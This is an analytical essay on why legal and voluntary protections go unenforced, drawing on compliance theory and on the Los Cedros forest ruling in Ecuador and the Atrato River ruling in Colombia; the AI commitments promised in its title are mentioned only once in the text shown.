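# Why declared protections go unenforced, and what this predicts for voluntary AI safety commitments

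## Declared protections and the reasons they go unenforced

A court in Ecuador ruled that the Los Cedros forest has rights, and the ruling stopped a mine. A Colombian court ruled that the Atrato River has rights too, but this led to little change. Both rulings were legally binding, so legal force alone cannot explain the difference.

A declared protection is a publicly stated right, rule or promise meant to protect something, such as a forest, a workforce or the users of a product. The implementation gap is the difference between what a declaration requires and what people do. Some declarations are legally binding, while others are soft law, meaning written norms such as declarations and codes that no court can enforce. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or state makes without a legal duty to make it. Many of AI companies' safety promises began as voluntary commitments.

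A commitment is durable if its maker still keeps it, without having weakened it, once doing so requires a sacrifice. If a company promises not to mine a mountain that has no ore, it gives up nothing by keeping its word indefinitely, so we learn nothing about the company when it does.

### The steps from declaration to effect

Seven things have to happen before a declaration changes the conduct of someone who would rather ignore it. Someone must state the duty, give a particular body the job, pay for the work and measure the results. If the results are bad, someone must be able to complain, someone else must rule on the complaint, and the ruling must carry a penalty for the offender.

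A declared protection can fail because its wording requires nothing. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer told governments to cooperate "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities", and it is hard to see how a government could violate that. Two years later the Montreal Protocol set a specific target, a 50 percent cut in the consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from 1986 levels by 2000. Chayes and Chayes (1993) trace this sequence in *On Compliance*, but they also warn that precision creates loopholes. The postwar trade agreement GATT banned import quotas, so lawyers in the Nixon administration invented an arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers "volunteered" to limit their own sales. A precise rule can also be wrong. Members of the international whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the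 quotas were too high.

An enforcement body and its funding matter most where the party making the promise is not the one that has to change its conduct. A government signs a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide, but power stations and drivers emit it. Cutting those emissions requires a statute, then detailed regulations, then officials with the skill and budget to apply them. A river or forest also cannot speak for itself, so some courts and legislatures appoint a guardian body, either people or an office, to speak and act for it.

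Measurement often fails for lack of the same resources. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of the member states had fully met the requirement to report their annual CFC consumption. Most of the missing reports were from developing countries, and a group of experts concluded that these countries lacked the technical knowledge to collect the data. Without this data, no one could tell whether these countries were complying with the rest of the treaty.

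*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes unusually clear failures of complaints and decisions in seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings raised money by selling monopolies over existing trades, although the common law courts had ruled against the practice and Parliament outlawed it in 1624. The wording was clear enough, but the king had power over both those who complained and those who decided. Parliament could present him with a list of grievances, but he could dissolve Parliament. Judges served at his pleasure, and the Crown dismissed two chief justices, Coke in 1616/17 and Crew in 1627, for ruling against it. GATT had a milder version of the same defect until the 1990s, because either side in a trade dispute, including the losing side, could veto the panel's report.

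The last factor is the sanction. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at several times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to turn away or detain ships without the right certificate. A day in detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine, and compliance became almost perfect. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) treats this as evidence for the power of sanctions. The case does support that view, but the new rule also made compliance easier to measure, because an inspector can see a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. The case cannot separate the effect of the sanction from the effect of better measurement.

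If any one step fails, an unwilling party can carry on. For illustration, if each of the seven steps worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷). Real failures are probably less independent, since a government that underfunds an agency is also likely to ignore complaints about it.

### Why promisers change their minds

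One reason people want to break a promise they made freely is that the best plan before the event stops being the best plan after it, even if their goals have not changed. Economists call this time inconsistency, and *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the argument its standard form.

Take two periods. The government chooses a policy in each, π₁ and π₂; citizens choose actions x₁ and x₂; and S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) measures how well society does. Citizens look ahead, so their first action depends on the policy they expect later. Write X₁ and X₂ for the rules by which they choose. When the second period arrives, x₁ lies in the past, and a government that now picks the best available π₂ will solve

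(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan as seen from the start solves a longer equation:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The added term is the effect of the expected later policy on earlier behaviour. Unless this effect is zero, the two equations have different solutions, and a government that is free to choose again will depart from its own best plan.

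Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where society does best if nobody builds. If the government announced that it would never pay for dams and levees, and people believed it, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are standing, it will be sensible to protect them. So they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would not have invested. The same reasoning extends to a protected forest. If mining companies expect a government to relent once they have spent money on exploration and hired local people, they have a reason to start exploring.

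Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that complaints about government are no surprise under a greedy despot or among citizens with conflicting goals, but that Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households. A promise can therefore be broken without bad faith. Kydland and Prescott proposed a rule that the policymaker cannot reconsider case by case, such as a law against building on the flood plain.

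That leaves the same difficulty, because someone still has to stop the policymaker from changing the rule. North and Weingast argue that a ruler can make his promises credible either by building a record of keeping them or by accepting constraints that prevent him from breaking them. They think a record alone has seldom been enough. A king who wants to borrow again next year has a reason to repay this year, but in a major war he may not survive that long, and the money in hand then matters more to him than any future loan. The Stuarts broke promises even without such a threat. A forced loan of just under £100,000 in 1617 went unpaid until 1628. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 on a promise to create only a fixed number, then sold more than that, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

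After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, Parliament could audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold over the next nine years, and North and Weingast interpret this as a sign of lenders' confidence in the new constraints. But this is one country's experience, and a major war with France gave the government more reason to borrow in the same years. In their account, the settlement also gave the king enough tax revenue to live on, which removed much of his motive for breaking promises. That may have mattered as much as the constraints, since taking powers away from the Crown had failed in the 1640s.

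### Policies that stay on paper

An organisation can also evade a promise without openly breaking it, by formally adopting a policy and carrying on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, following Meyer and Rowan (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* argues that organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures partly because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Often they interfere with it, and strict enforcement would then only create a public record of the conflict.

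So managers keep the structure but loosen its connection to daily practice. They state goals vaguely and count activities instead of results; in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". They leave implementation to professionals whom nobody supervises closely, and they keep inspection rare and ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often go along with this, as they also find it easier to accept credentials than to check what is behind them.

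The paper illustrates its propositions but does not test them. If it is right, it predicts that a decoupled commitment will have plenty of visible apparatus at the start of the sequence (a policy, an office, an annual statement) and very little at the measurement step. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. In their view, the people inside mostly act in good faith, and their confidence in one another keeps the arrangement going.

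### Unable or unwilling

Whether stronger enforcement would close the implementation gap depends on what caused the gap. The best-known exchange on this question is about treaties. Chayes and Chayes argue that governments seldom set out to violate the agreements they sign. They attribute violations to ambiguous language, a lack of the money and expertise needed to comply, and the time it takes to change an economy. A few years after signing, many countries will therefore be short of the target but on their way to it. If they are right, punishment would do little to improve compliance, and clearer rules, technical help and open reporting would do more.

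They say that states generally keep their agreements, but call this an assumption that nobody can verify by counting. It is unclear, for example, how much credit Iraq should get for respecting the borders of Turkey and Jordan in the years when it invaded Iran and Kuwait. They defend the assumption by arguing that states negotiate treaties with great care, which would be pointless if the text did not constrain them. They also argue that officials follow established rules by habit, because weighing the pros and cons afresh each time takes effort they would rather spend elsewhere.

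Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is high but deny that this means much, because governments avoid treaties they expect to fail to comply with. High compliance may therefore mean only that governments promised little. Downs and colleagues give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestra. She attends concerts, hears very few mistakes, and concludes that rehearsals were a waste of money, but she overlooks that the orchestra switched to easier music.

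They measure how much a treaty asks by its depth, the distance between what it requires and what the parties would have done without it. By this measure, several celebrated agreements look shallow. SALT II, the arms treaty of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, which Chayes and Chayes use to show a regime gaining strength over time. In a simple model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperation as the agreed cuts get deeper. A 5 percent cut holds if each side can punish a violation for two periods, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut beyond about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result is that deeper promises need stronger enforcement.

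The same reasoning applies to who signs. A commitment may be wrongly credited with good conduct when those who already behaved well were the ones who signed, which is known as a selection effect. If the cleanest firms in an industry join a code, members will outperform non-members before the code has had any influence. Avoiding this error requires an estimate of what the signers would have done anyway, and Downs and colleagues admit that such estimates are crude. They also concede that some arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without any provision for enforcement, though they suspect that the Soviet Union's political collapse had changed what its government wanted.

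Incapacity and unwillingness each explain some broken promises. Missing CFC reports from poor countries fit Chayes and Chayes's account, because fines would not have taught anyone to collect the data. Their account does not fit Japan's warships between the world wars. Under a naval treaty that capped warship size, Japan built one cruiser 20 percent above its announced weight and a battleship 95 percent above, which is hard to do through ambiguity or lack of skill. As a rule of thumb, incapacity explains more when keeping the promise is a small burden relative to its benefits and the promiser is poor, and unwillingness explains more when the promiser would gain by breaking it.

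### The uses of an empty promise

The record of human rights treaties gives some support to the view that a promise nobody enforces is worthless. Guatemala ratified its first treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six of the main ones by 1992, yet violations there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), who report the case in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, argue that governments often ratify treaties as window dressing because the monitoring bodies have no power over them. Ratification can even do harm when a repressive government gets credit for it and then faces less pressure.

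But they also argue that the treaties made human rights a standard that almost every government had publicly accepted, and that activists used this standard to press for change. Their statistical analysis of repression between 1976 and 1999 supported both parts of the argument. Ratification by itself did not reliably help, but links to international civil society did. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons is more optimistic and finds that ratification leads to better practices on average. She focuses on the people whose rights are at stake more than on the United Nations or foreign governments. Ratifying a treaty, she argues, makes clear that a government is accountable at home as well as abroad. A government that has explicitly agreed not to educate boys ahead of girls, for example, can less easily use a shortage of money as an excuse for doing so.

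The two findings differ on whether signing itself helps, but both suggest that an empty promise can matter years later, when a citizen may cite its wording in a complaint and a court may rule on it. This requires people who are free to complain and judges who are free to hear them, so the argument that empty promises can help is weakest where governments treat their critics worst.

### A condition for keeping a promise

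Much of the above fits into one inequality. Let C be the cost of keeping a promise over some period, p the chance that someone detects a breach, S the sanction that follows, and R the loss of reputation the promiser expects from a breach. A promiser who weighs only these things keeps the promise as long as

C < p × S + R.

Downs and colleagues argue that to deter a violation, punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violator gains, and that it doesn't matter whether the punishment is fair or proportionate to the harm. If no one can bring a complaint or no one will rule on it, the expected sanction S is zero, however large the penalty in the statute.

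In an invented example, a timber company promises to leave a forest standing, which costs it $4 million a year in lost profit. Inspectors would detect logging one time in four, the fine is $12 million, and the company expects a breach to cost it $2 million in reputation. The expected cost of a breach is 0.25 × $12 million + $2 million = $5 million, which is more than the $4 million in lost profit, so the company keeps its promise.

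| Situation (invented figures, $ million a year) | Cost C | p × S | Reputation R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Keeps the promise |
| No sanction, reputation only | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | Breaks it |
| Third year, after cost rises 20% a year | 5.76 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Breaks it |
| Third year, with detection one time in three | 5.76 | 4.0 | 2.0 | Keeps it |
| Rivals log freely | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Breaks it |

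Voluntary commitments usually carry no sanction, and without one the company would keep its word only while the cost stayed under $2 million. If timber prices raise the cost by a fifth each year, a promise that was safe at the start fails in the third year, even though no one has lied and enforcement hasn't changed. Better inspection would save the promise only briefly, because a cost that keeps rising at that rate eventually exceeds any fixed penalty. In the fourth year the cost reaches $6.9 million, and inspectors would have to catch more than two in five breaches for the company to keep its promise.

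Rivals who do not make or keep the same promise can shift both sides of the inequality against keeping it. In the last row, they take customers from the company that abstains, which raises its cost from $4 million to $7 million. The reputational loss also halves, because buyers who see everyone logging no longer single out one offender. Similarly, governments under eleven international fisheries commissions saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey limits that other countries' boats were likely to ignore. Compliance improved after coastal states gained control of waters out to 200 miles and could enforce one set of rules on every boat there.

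The condition leaves out people who keep promises because they think they should, and organisations that keep them out of routine. Chayes and Chayes are right that most officials do not continually recalculate whether to comply, but officials are likely to start when the cost of complying jumps or a rival pulls ahead. If a promiser lacks the means to comply, C is in effect infinite, and raising the fine will not help.

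## Los Cedros in Ecuador: a ruling that stopped a mine

Ecuador's 2008 constitution removes one common obstacle to enforcement by letting anyone complain on nature's behalf. As Cepeda-Hanley explains in *Pacha Mama vs. the State*, people who sue do not have to show that they have suffered any harm themselves. Nearly two-thirds of voters approved the text, which made Ecuador the first country to give nature constitutional rights. Articles 71 to 74 grant nature the right to exist, to maintain and regenerate its life cycles, and to be restored. Article 73 also requires the state to restrict activities that could wipe out species, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles. But Ecuador has no specific law that puts these articles into practice, so judges have had to work out what they require.

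### The concessions and the lawsuit

Los Cedros is a cloud forest in northwestern Ecuador, home to more than 200 species at high risk of extinction, including the spectacled bear. In 1994 the government declared 6,400 hectares a protected forest and banned all activities incompatible with that status. In March 2017 the mining ministry nonetheless granted two concessions there to the state mining company, ENAMI. The concessions gave ENAMI exploration rights over 68 percent of the forest, according to Mongabay (2020). That December the environment ministry approved the first phase of exploration with an "environmental registration", a permit meant for projects with little environmental impact. The forest's protected status and the constitution both already applied, but neither prevented the concessions or the permit.

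ENAMI explored with a Canadian partner, Cornerstone Capital Resources. In November 2018 the municipality of Cotacachi, where the forest lies, sued the environment minister and ENAMI's general manager. Eight days later a local judge rejected the suit as a purely administrative matter. The provincial court reversed that decision in June 2019 and annulled the permit, but only because nobody had properly consulted the nearby communities. ENAMI appealed and kept pressing to enter the forest. The Constitutional Court, the country's highest, then took up the case and ruled for the forest on 10 November 2021 by seven votes to two.

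The Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021) relies heavily on the precautionary principle, the idea that the state should act against a grave risk before scientists are certain of it. Judges applying it must consider whether an activity could do serious and irreversible harm, whether the science is uncertain, and whether the state has taken effective protective measures in time. The defendants argued that exploration would have only minor effects. The Court disagreed, citing the forest's rare species and its role in supplying water to thousands of people. The Court had an unusual amount of research to draw on, since scientists have published more than 140 papers on the reserve, according to YES! Magazine (2024).

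The Court also found that the government had violated the neighbouring communities' rights to water, a healthy environment and consultation. The companies had held information meetings, but the judges ruled that the state cannot delegate its duty to consult, and that a permit issued without consultation is void.

Some judges in the majority had doubts about the reasoning. Enrique Herrería warned that scientists rarely settle a question completely, so a test based on uncertainty could block almost anything. He preferred to require a real possibility of the harms listed in Article 73, and thought Los Cedros met this stricter test too. Karla Andrade and Daniela Salazar objected that the Court had not explained why a single forest needed to be recognized as a rights holder when the constitution already protected nature as a whole.

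The provincial court had shown that the lack of consultation was enough to void the permit. But if that had been the only ground, the government could have consulted the communities and issued a new permit. The Constitutional Court prevented this by ruling that mining in Los Cedros would violate the forest's own rights.

### The orders and how far officials obeyed them

Two and a half years later, researchers at New York University's MOTH Project assessed the results in *The Impact of the Rights of Nature* (2024). They visited the forest in October 2022 and May 2024, reviewed official records and other documents, and interviewed residents, scientists, lawyers and officials. They scored compliance with each order as of June 2024 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means acting against the order, 2 means no compliance, 3 means compliance with notable issues, 4 means compliance with minor issues,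 and 5 means full compliance. The Ombudsman in the table is a public office that the Court told to monitor the other parties.

| Order | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ENAMI and its partners must leave, remove any structures and reforest | Companies 5 | No activity since the ruling; the forest was regrowing unaided |
| Nobody may violate the forest's rights within its boundaries | All actors 4 | No mining, but three small ranches inside |
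| The ministry must promote a management plan within six months, covering six topics | Ministry 4 | The plan covers all six |
| Communities, local governments and scientists must take part in the plan | Ministry 3 | They did, but the ministry did not carry out the plan |
| The Ombudsman must monitor work on the plan | Ombudsman 5, ministry 3 | The Ombudsman pressed hard; the ministry was slow to answer |
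| Both must report on the plan within 30 days | Ministry 4, Ombudsman 4 | Both reported many months late |
| The ministry must train permit officials within 90 days, with the Ombudsman | Ministry 3, Ombudsman 4 | A one-day course, five months after the judgment |
| The Ombudsman must inspect the forest every quarter for a year | Ombudsman 3 | Three visits in nearly two years |
| The ministry must take all measures necessary to preserve the forest | Ministry 2 | Nothing beyond writing the plan |
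| The ministry must revise the rules for permits within a year | Ministry 2 | No public sign of a revision |
| All authorities must guarantee nature's rights in their decisions | All authorities 2 | Some progress in the courts, large gaps elsewhere |

The Court also confirmed the annulment of the exploration and water permits, and ordered the ministry and the body that administers the courts to publicise the judgment. The researchers did not score these orders separately, but noted that the government did publicise the judgment.

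The ministry's seven scores average 3.0, and the Ombudsman's four average 4.0. The ministry's average overstates what it did, because it includes a 4 for what the ministry wrote in the management plan. Officials held workshops and interviews with ten communities, compared with three for an earlier plan, and published the new plan in November 2022. By mid-2024 they had carried out none of its action items. This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, although the researchers also point to obstacles outside the ministry. A citizens' committee was supposed to monitor compliance, but its members disagreed about mining, and its mandate ended without a report. A second committee, which was supposed to find money for the plan, never started work.

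The Ombudsman's inspections also fell short. Officials did not enter the forest on the first inspection, and on later ones bad weather and difficult terrain limited them to three of the five sites where the companies had worked. The researchers could also rely on the Los Cedros Scientific Station, a private station that monitors the forest with camera traps and rangers, for evidence that mining had stopped. Residents and the researchers' own visits confirmed that it had.

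That finding is therefore solid, but the scores are judgements by a project that openly promotes rights of nature. The researchers also say that without the ruling, Los Cedros would very likely have suffered the damage seen at other mines. That claim is harder to establish, because ENAMI and Cornerstone were still exploring and might never have found a deposit worth mining.

### Orders to stop and orders to act

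An order to stop is easier to enforce than an order to act, partly because officials can comply with it by doing nothing. Once the Court had annulled the permit, the companies had no legal right to explore, and officials only had to refrain from issuing another. The management plan needs staff, money and cooperation every year. If officials turn to other work, the plan lapses and they violate the order.

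The order to leave also named a single company and its partners, so anyone who found a new camp or trail in the forest would know they had broken it. The duty to take "all necessary measures" names no particular step and sets no date, so it is hard to prove when it has been violated. Where the Court did set dates, the Ombudsman could press for compliance. The ministry ignored a first letter about the plan in January 2022, but answered within four days when a second went to its highest authority in March. This pressure produced a plan and a training course, but not the work that was supposed to follow.

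Local people had reasons to watch over the forest. The communities around Los Cedros drink water that comes from or flows through it, the municipality had brought the lawsuit, and the Scientific Station had monitored the forest since 1988. But the Station had only a dozen people, and its income fell when rising violence in Ecuador drove tourists away. Its founder, Josef DeCoux, died shortly before the study came out, which left ownership of the land uncertain.

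Leaving also cost the companies little. They had opened trails and put up temporary camps but had built little else, so they mainly lost the chance of a future mine. Even so, the provincial court's annulment in 2019 had not settled the matter. *Are Rights of Nature Working?*, an OpenGlobalRights article by members of the study team, dates the end of mining operations to the month after the Constitutional Court's ruling, when ENAMI had no higher national court to appeal to.

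### The same constitution elsewhere

The first successful lawsuit under the new articles had a much weaker result. A road project in the province of Loja was dumping rubble into the Vilcabamba River, and landowners whose property had flooded and eroded sued on the river's behalf. In 2011 the provincial court ordered an end to the dumping, a clean-up and a public apology. The local government largely ignored the ruling, according to Cepeda-Hanley. Bustos reports in *Rethinking Nature's Rights* that the plaintiffs were back in court in 2018, complaining that nobody had enforced the ruling.

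Oil drilling in Yasuní National Park is a harder test because the state would have to give up a working business. In August 2023 nearly 60 percent of voters chose to end drilling in an area called Block 43, and the Constitutional Court gave the government a year to dismantle the operation. In January 2024 the government said it needed to keep drilling because of its armed conflict with criminal gangs, and the energy ministry proposed a phase-out lasting until 2029. In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered an immediate halt. By May 2026 the government had closed 10 of the block's 247 wells. At the average pace since the vote, closing the rest would take more than sixty years.

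Yasuní shows that the type of order alone cannot fully explain Los Cedros. Dismantling wells requires continuing work, which fits the explanation. But the government also kept pumping oil, even though the site was known, the mandate was clear and activists were watching closely. The most obvious difference is the cost of complying, because Los Cedros had only the prospect of a mine, while Yasuní was already producing oil. The violation at Yasuní was easy to detect, but no penalty has so far outweighed that cost.

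Courts have ruled both ways in other mining disputes. In 2022 the Constitutional Court voided concessions on the land of the A'i Cofán people of Sinangoe because the state had not obtained their consent. The same year, the provincial court in Loja refused to protect the Fierro Urco wetland because Los Cedros was a forest, not a wetland. Cepeda-Hanley considers this a misreading of the Los Cedros ruling, since the Constitutional Court had based its test on the risk of severe harm in any ecosystem.

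In March 2024, the government sent hundreds of police and soldiers to Palo Quemado, where the Canadian company Atico Mining wanted to dig, to push through a community consultation. At least 15 people were injured, and more than 70 faced terrorism charges after the protests. Atico got its environmental licence in February 2026. The state had formally consulted people, but under conditions that made it hard for them to refuse.

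Bustos blames much of this record on missing guidance, arguing that judges and officials cannot tell what a right as broad as nature's right to exist requires of them, and wants legislation, clearer court instructions, and expert commissions to fill the gap. Cepeda-Hanley puts more weight on the state's dependence on oil and mining revenue, and expects nature's rights to remain vulnerable as long as that dependence lasts. Vague duties did go unfulfilled at Los Cedros, which supports Bustos's view. But the Yasuní mandate specified the block and the deadline, and the Los Cedros plan had indicators and timetables. Neither was carried out, so better guidance would help most where officials are willing to follow it.

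### Changes since the study

The study's scores date from June 2024, before President Daniel Noboa dissolved the environment ministry in July 2025 and gave its work to the Ministry of Energy and Mines. The Court had addressed its unfinished orders on permits and preservation to the old ministry, so the ministry that promotes mining is now also responsible for carrying them out.

Noboa also asked voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution, which environmentalists feared would drop the rights of nature. More than 60 percent voted no in November 2025, so those rights remain in the constitution. The government then turned to ordinary legislation, and in February 2026 the National Assembly voted 77 to 70 for a law that replaces environmental licences for mining projects with "simplified authorizations". Indigenous and environmental groups challenged the law in the Constitutional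 Court in March and April.

The government has since reopened the national register of mining concessions. Ecuadorinmediato's *CEDENMA cuestiona reapertura del catastro minero y advierte impactos ambientales* (2026) reports that a coalition of environmental groups criticises the reopening as part of targets agreed with the International Monetary Fund. For Los Cedros, the concern is that the Court annulled the exploration and water permits but did not expressly cancel the concession titles. But it also banned mining in the forest and declared that its judgment prevails over every authorisation ENAMI holds, so reviving the project would mean openly defying the Court.

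People elsewhere in Ecuador are still using the constitution to challenge mining. Ecuadorinmediato's *Comunidades piden declarar la vulneración de derechos colectivos y de la naturaleza* (2026) reports that in November 2026 community representatives and a federation of Indigenous and peasant organisations asked a court in Cuenca to annul the permits for a mining project at Aguarongo. They say that officials again failed to guarantee prior consultation. They are challenging several documents, including a certificate that the merged ministry issued in June.

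## The Atrato River in Colombia: a ruling followed by little change

Colombia's Constitutional Court could not stop mining on the Atrato River by annulling permits, as Ecuador's judges could at Los Cedros, because almost none of the Atrato miners had permits. *Implementing Nature's Rights in Colombia* (Richardson and Bustos, 2023) reports that 99.2 percent of the 527 mining operations on record in 2011 in Chocó, the department around the river, had no legal title.

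The Atrato flows through rainforest in northwestern Colombia, and the Afro-descendant and Indigenous communities along it depend on the river for food and transport. People mined gold there on a small scale before the Spanish conquest, but in the 1980s illegal operators began bringing in heavy machinery and using mercury and cyanide to extract it. Mercury builds up in fish, which many residents eat. *Biomonitoring of Mercury and Lead Levels in the Blood of Children* cites measurements of up to 6.47 micrograms of mercury per gram of hair in residents along the Río Quito, a tributary. US regulators treat about 1 microgram per gram as the safe limit.

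### The lawsuit and the orders

In 2015, four community organisations, represented by the legal group Tierra Digna, sued government agencies rather than the miners. They argued that the state had violated their rights by failing to control the mining. They used a *tutela*, a procedure that lets individuals ask a judge to protect their fundamental rights. Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Constitutional Court inspected the river basin and ruled for the communities on 10 November 2016.

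In *Sentencia T-622/16* (2016), the Court warned that pollution from illegal mining could harm people's health, reduce the food and medicine they get from the forest, and change their customs. Because it treated the river's welfare and the communities' way of life as inseparable, the Court declared the river, its basin and its tributaries a legal subject with rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration.

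Each order named the agencies responsible, the measures required and a time limit. The main orders, and what came of them, were as follows.

| Order | What the Court required | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The state and the communities must act together as the river's guardians | A joint commission, with 14 community guardians behind it |
| 5 | A plan to decontaminate the river and restore its ecosystems | A plan adopted in 2019 that runs to 2040, revised in 2025 |
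| 6 | A plan to eradicate illegal mining | Military raids, but mining has spread |
| 7 | Recovery of traditional livelihoods and food supplies | Some public money for small community enterprises |
| 8 | Studies of contamination and its effects on health | A $3 million grant in early 2019 to begin them |
| 9 | A committee to follow up on all of this | Repeated warnings, with no reported penalties by 2020 |

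The time limits had little force at first. Community members said that 18 months to two years passed before several agencies had received formal notice, understood what the ruling meant and started a proper dialogue, according to *Case study report on rights of rivers in practice* (Rodríguez-Blásquez, Kim and colleagues, Stockholm Environment Institute, June 2026).

Three public watchdogs monitored compliance with the judgment: the Procuraduría, which disciplines officials; the Contraloría, which audits spending; and the Defensoría, the ombudsman's office. They published their *Primer Informe de seguimiento a las órdenes emitidas por la Corte Constitucional* (2017) the year after the judgment. An administrative tribunal supervised the process, and the Constitutional Court kept the power to check compliance itself, as the Comité de Seguimiento's *Segundo Informe* (2018) explains.

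### The evidence since 2016

Richardson and Bustos studied government documents and hearings and interviewed a few lawyers, judges and officials. They found that agencies had largely failed to comply with the ruling and that illegal mining and armed conflict continued. Most of their evidence on the Atrato dates from 2018 to 2020, and they could not reach the communities that had sued. Their method is good for tracing what each agency did, but it does not measure the river's condition.

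By 2023, seven years after the ruling, the joint commission had improved communication between the riverside communities and the national government. But most of the work under the judgment was still preparatory, and progress on pollution had been limited.

In *From Maps to Mandates*, Ríos-Orjuela and colleagues used satellite maps to track ten types of vegetation cover from 2006 to 2023, with a statistical method that allowed for curved trends. Natural vegetation kept shrinking, especially on land governed by Afro-Colombian community councils, where mining and infrastructure were expanding. Indigenous reservations changed less.

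Because the maps start ten years before the judgment, they can show that the ruling did not end the losses, but not how much vegetation would have disappeared without it. Estimating that would require a similar basin that no court had ruled on. The San Juan and Baudó rivers, also in Chocó, might have served as the comparison, since residents there were still seeking the same recognition when Richardson and Bustos did their research.

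Vegetation is also an imperfect measure of mining. *Deforestation trends in Afro-descendant and indigenous territories of the Chocó Biogeographic*, another satellite study, found the fastest deforestation between 2016 and 2018 in an Indigenous community where agriculture (40 percent) and forestry (33 percent) were the leading activities. An effective mining ban would not have stopped that deforestation.

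Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed five people in Colombia, including state and community guardians. One interviewee estimated that mining had affected about 50,000 more hectares of the basin since the judgment. The satellite maps also show mining expanding, but one person's estimate is weak evidence of the exact area. The interviews are better evidence of how the new institutions work, because the interviewees took part in those institutions.

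The ombudsman's office, one of the three watchdogs, similarly said in 2024 that it had seen no evidence of progress towards effective conservation in the region since 2016, according to Seed Daily.

Meira's *The Atrato River Was Given Rights* cites recent studies that found moderate to high ecological risk from mercury in the sediment and continued accumulation in fish. But mercury can persist for decades, so it would still be there even if every miner had left in 2016. The continued spread of mining is better evidence that the orders failed.

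### Armed groups, unlicensed miners and divided agencies

Armed groups make it dangerous to enforce the ruling. Left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries were expanding their territory in the region by 2018, and illegal mining had links to drug cartels. Soon after the judgment, soldiers raided mining sites and destroyed equipment, but then left. Armed groups took revenge on local people who had opposed the mining, and killed some community leaders. The government gave other leaders mobile phones and bulletproof vests, but parts of the basin have no phone signal, and a heavy vest can drown someone who falls into the river.

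The miners were also hard to stop by legal means because they had no licence for a court to annul. Some repaired the dredging barges that the authorities had disabled, and other wrecked barges stayed in the river and polluted it. The follow-up committee urged the defence authorities to target the miners' suppliers and the places where they sold their gold, but Tierra Digna's lawyer said in 2019 that the military was still relying on raids and on bombing the miners' equipment. Many local people mined because they had no other work, so they had a reason to return if the authorities closed a site without offering an alternative.

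More than 30 state institutions had duties under the judgment, but the Court had not clearly put any of them in charge. They sometimes worked against each other. The environment ministry had banned all mining machinery on the Río Quito, but two dredging barges continued to work there. Defence officials said the mayor of Quibdó, Chocó's capital, had given the barges permission. National agencies kept granting mining concessions in the basin. Local governments tended to see the ruling as a drain on their budgets.

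The plans also lacked steady funding. Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues identify about $8.4 million for community enterprises, $2.2 million to restore 300 hectares of mined land, and $5.2 million to restore close to 7,000 hectares under another programme, which together come to less than $16 million. The two restoration programmes cost about $7,300 and $740 a hectare. If mining really did damage another 50,000 hectares, restoring them would cost almost $370 million at the mined-land rate and $37 million at the lower one. In 2023 the government wrote the ruling and funding for it into the National Development Plan, as ABColombia notes in *River Atrato First River in Colombia to be Awarded Rights*, but the money still arrives project by project.

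### Guardians who cannot compel

The Court first planned for one guardian from the state and one from the communities. Community organisations objected that one person could not represent such a large and varied basin. They created a body of 14 guardians, half women and half men, from seven organisations. This body represents the communities on the commission, and the environment ministry represents the state.

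The community guardians can influence the commission's decisions, but they have no budget of their own and rely on state agencies for travel and other logistics. They cannot stop the mining agency from granting a concession or make the defence ministry change its tactics.

The environment ministry, which is the river's legal representative for the state, has a conflict of interest because the communities had sued it and the Court's orders require it to act. If the ministry neglects the river, one of its own officials has the clearest authority to complain on the river's behalf. In its *Auto de verificación de cumplimiento No. 004* (2020), the supervising tribunal set out to check how well the ministry was representing the river.

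The watchdogs had more power than the guardians but made little use of it. In late 2018 the follow-up committee threatened disciplinary action, and some members of its expert panel suggested seeking a contempt of court finding. By March 2020 no one had reported any penalties. Tierra Digna's lawyer warned that agencies would start to treat the judgment as a joke.

### Lack of capacity and lack of will

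Much of this fits Chayes and Chayes's view that parties often break promises because they cannot keep them. Fining a minister would not have driven armed groups from the river. To end illegal mining, the state would have needed to keep security forces in remote rainforest and find other work for the people who made their living from mining.

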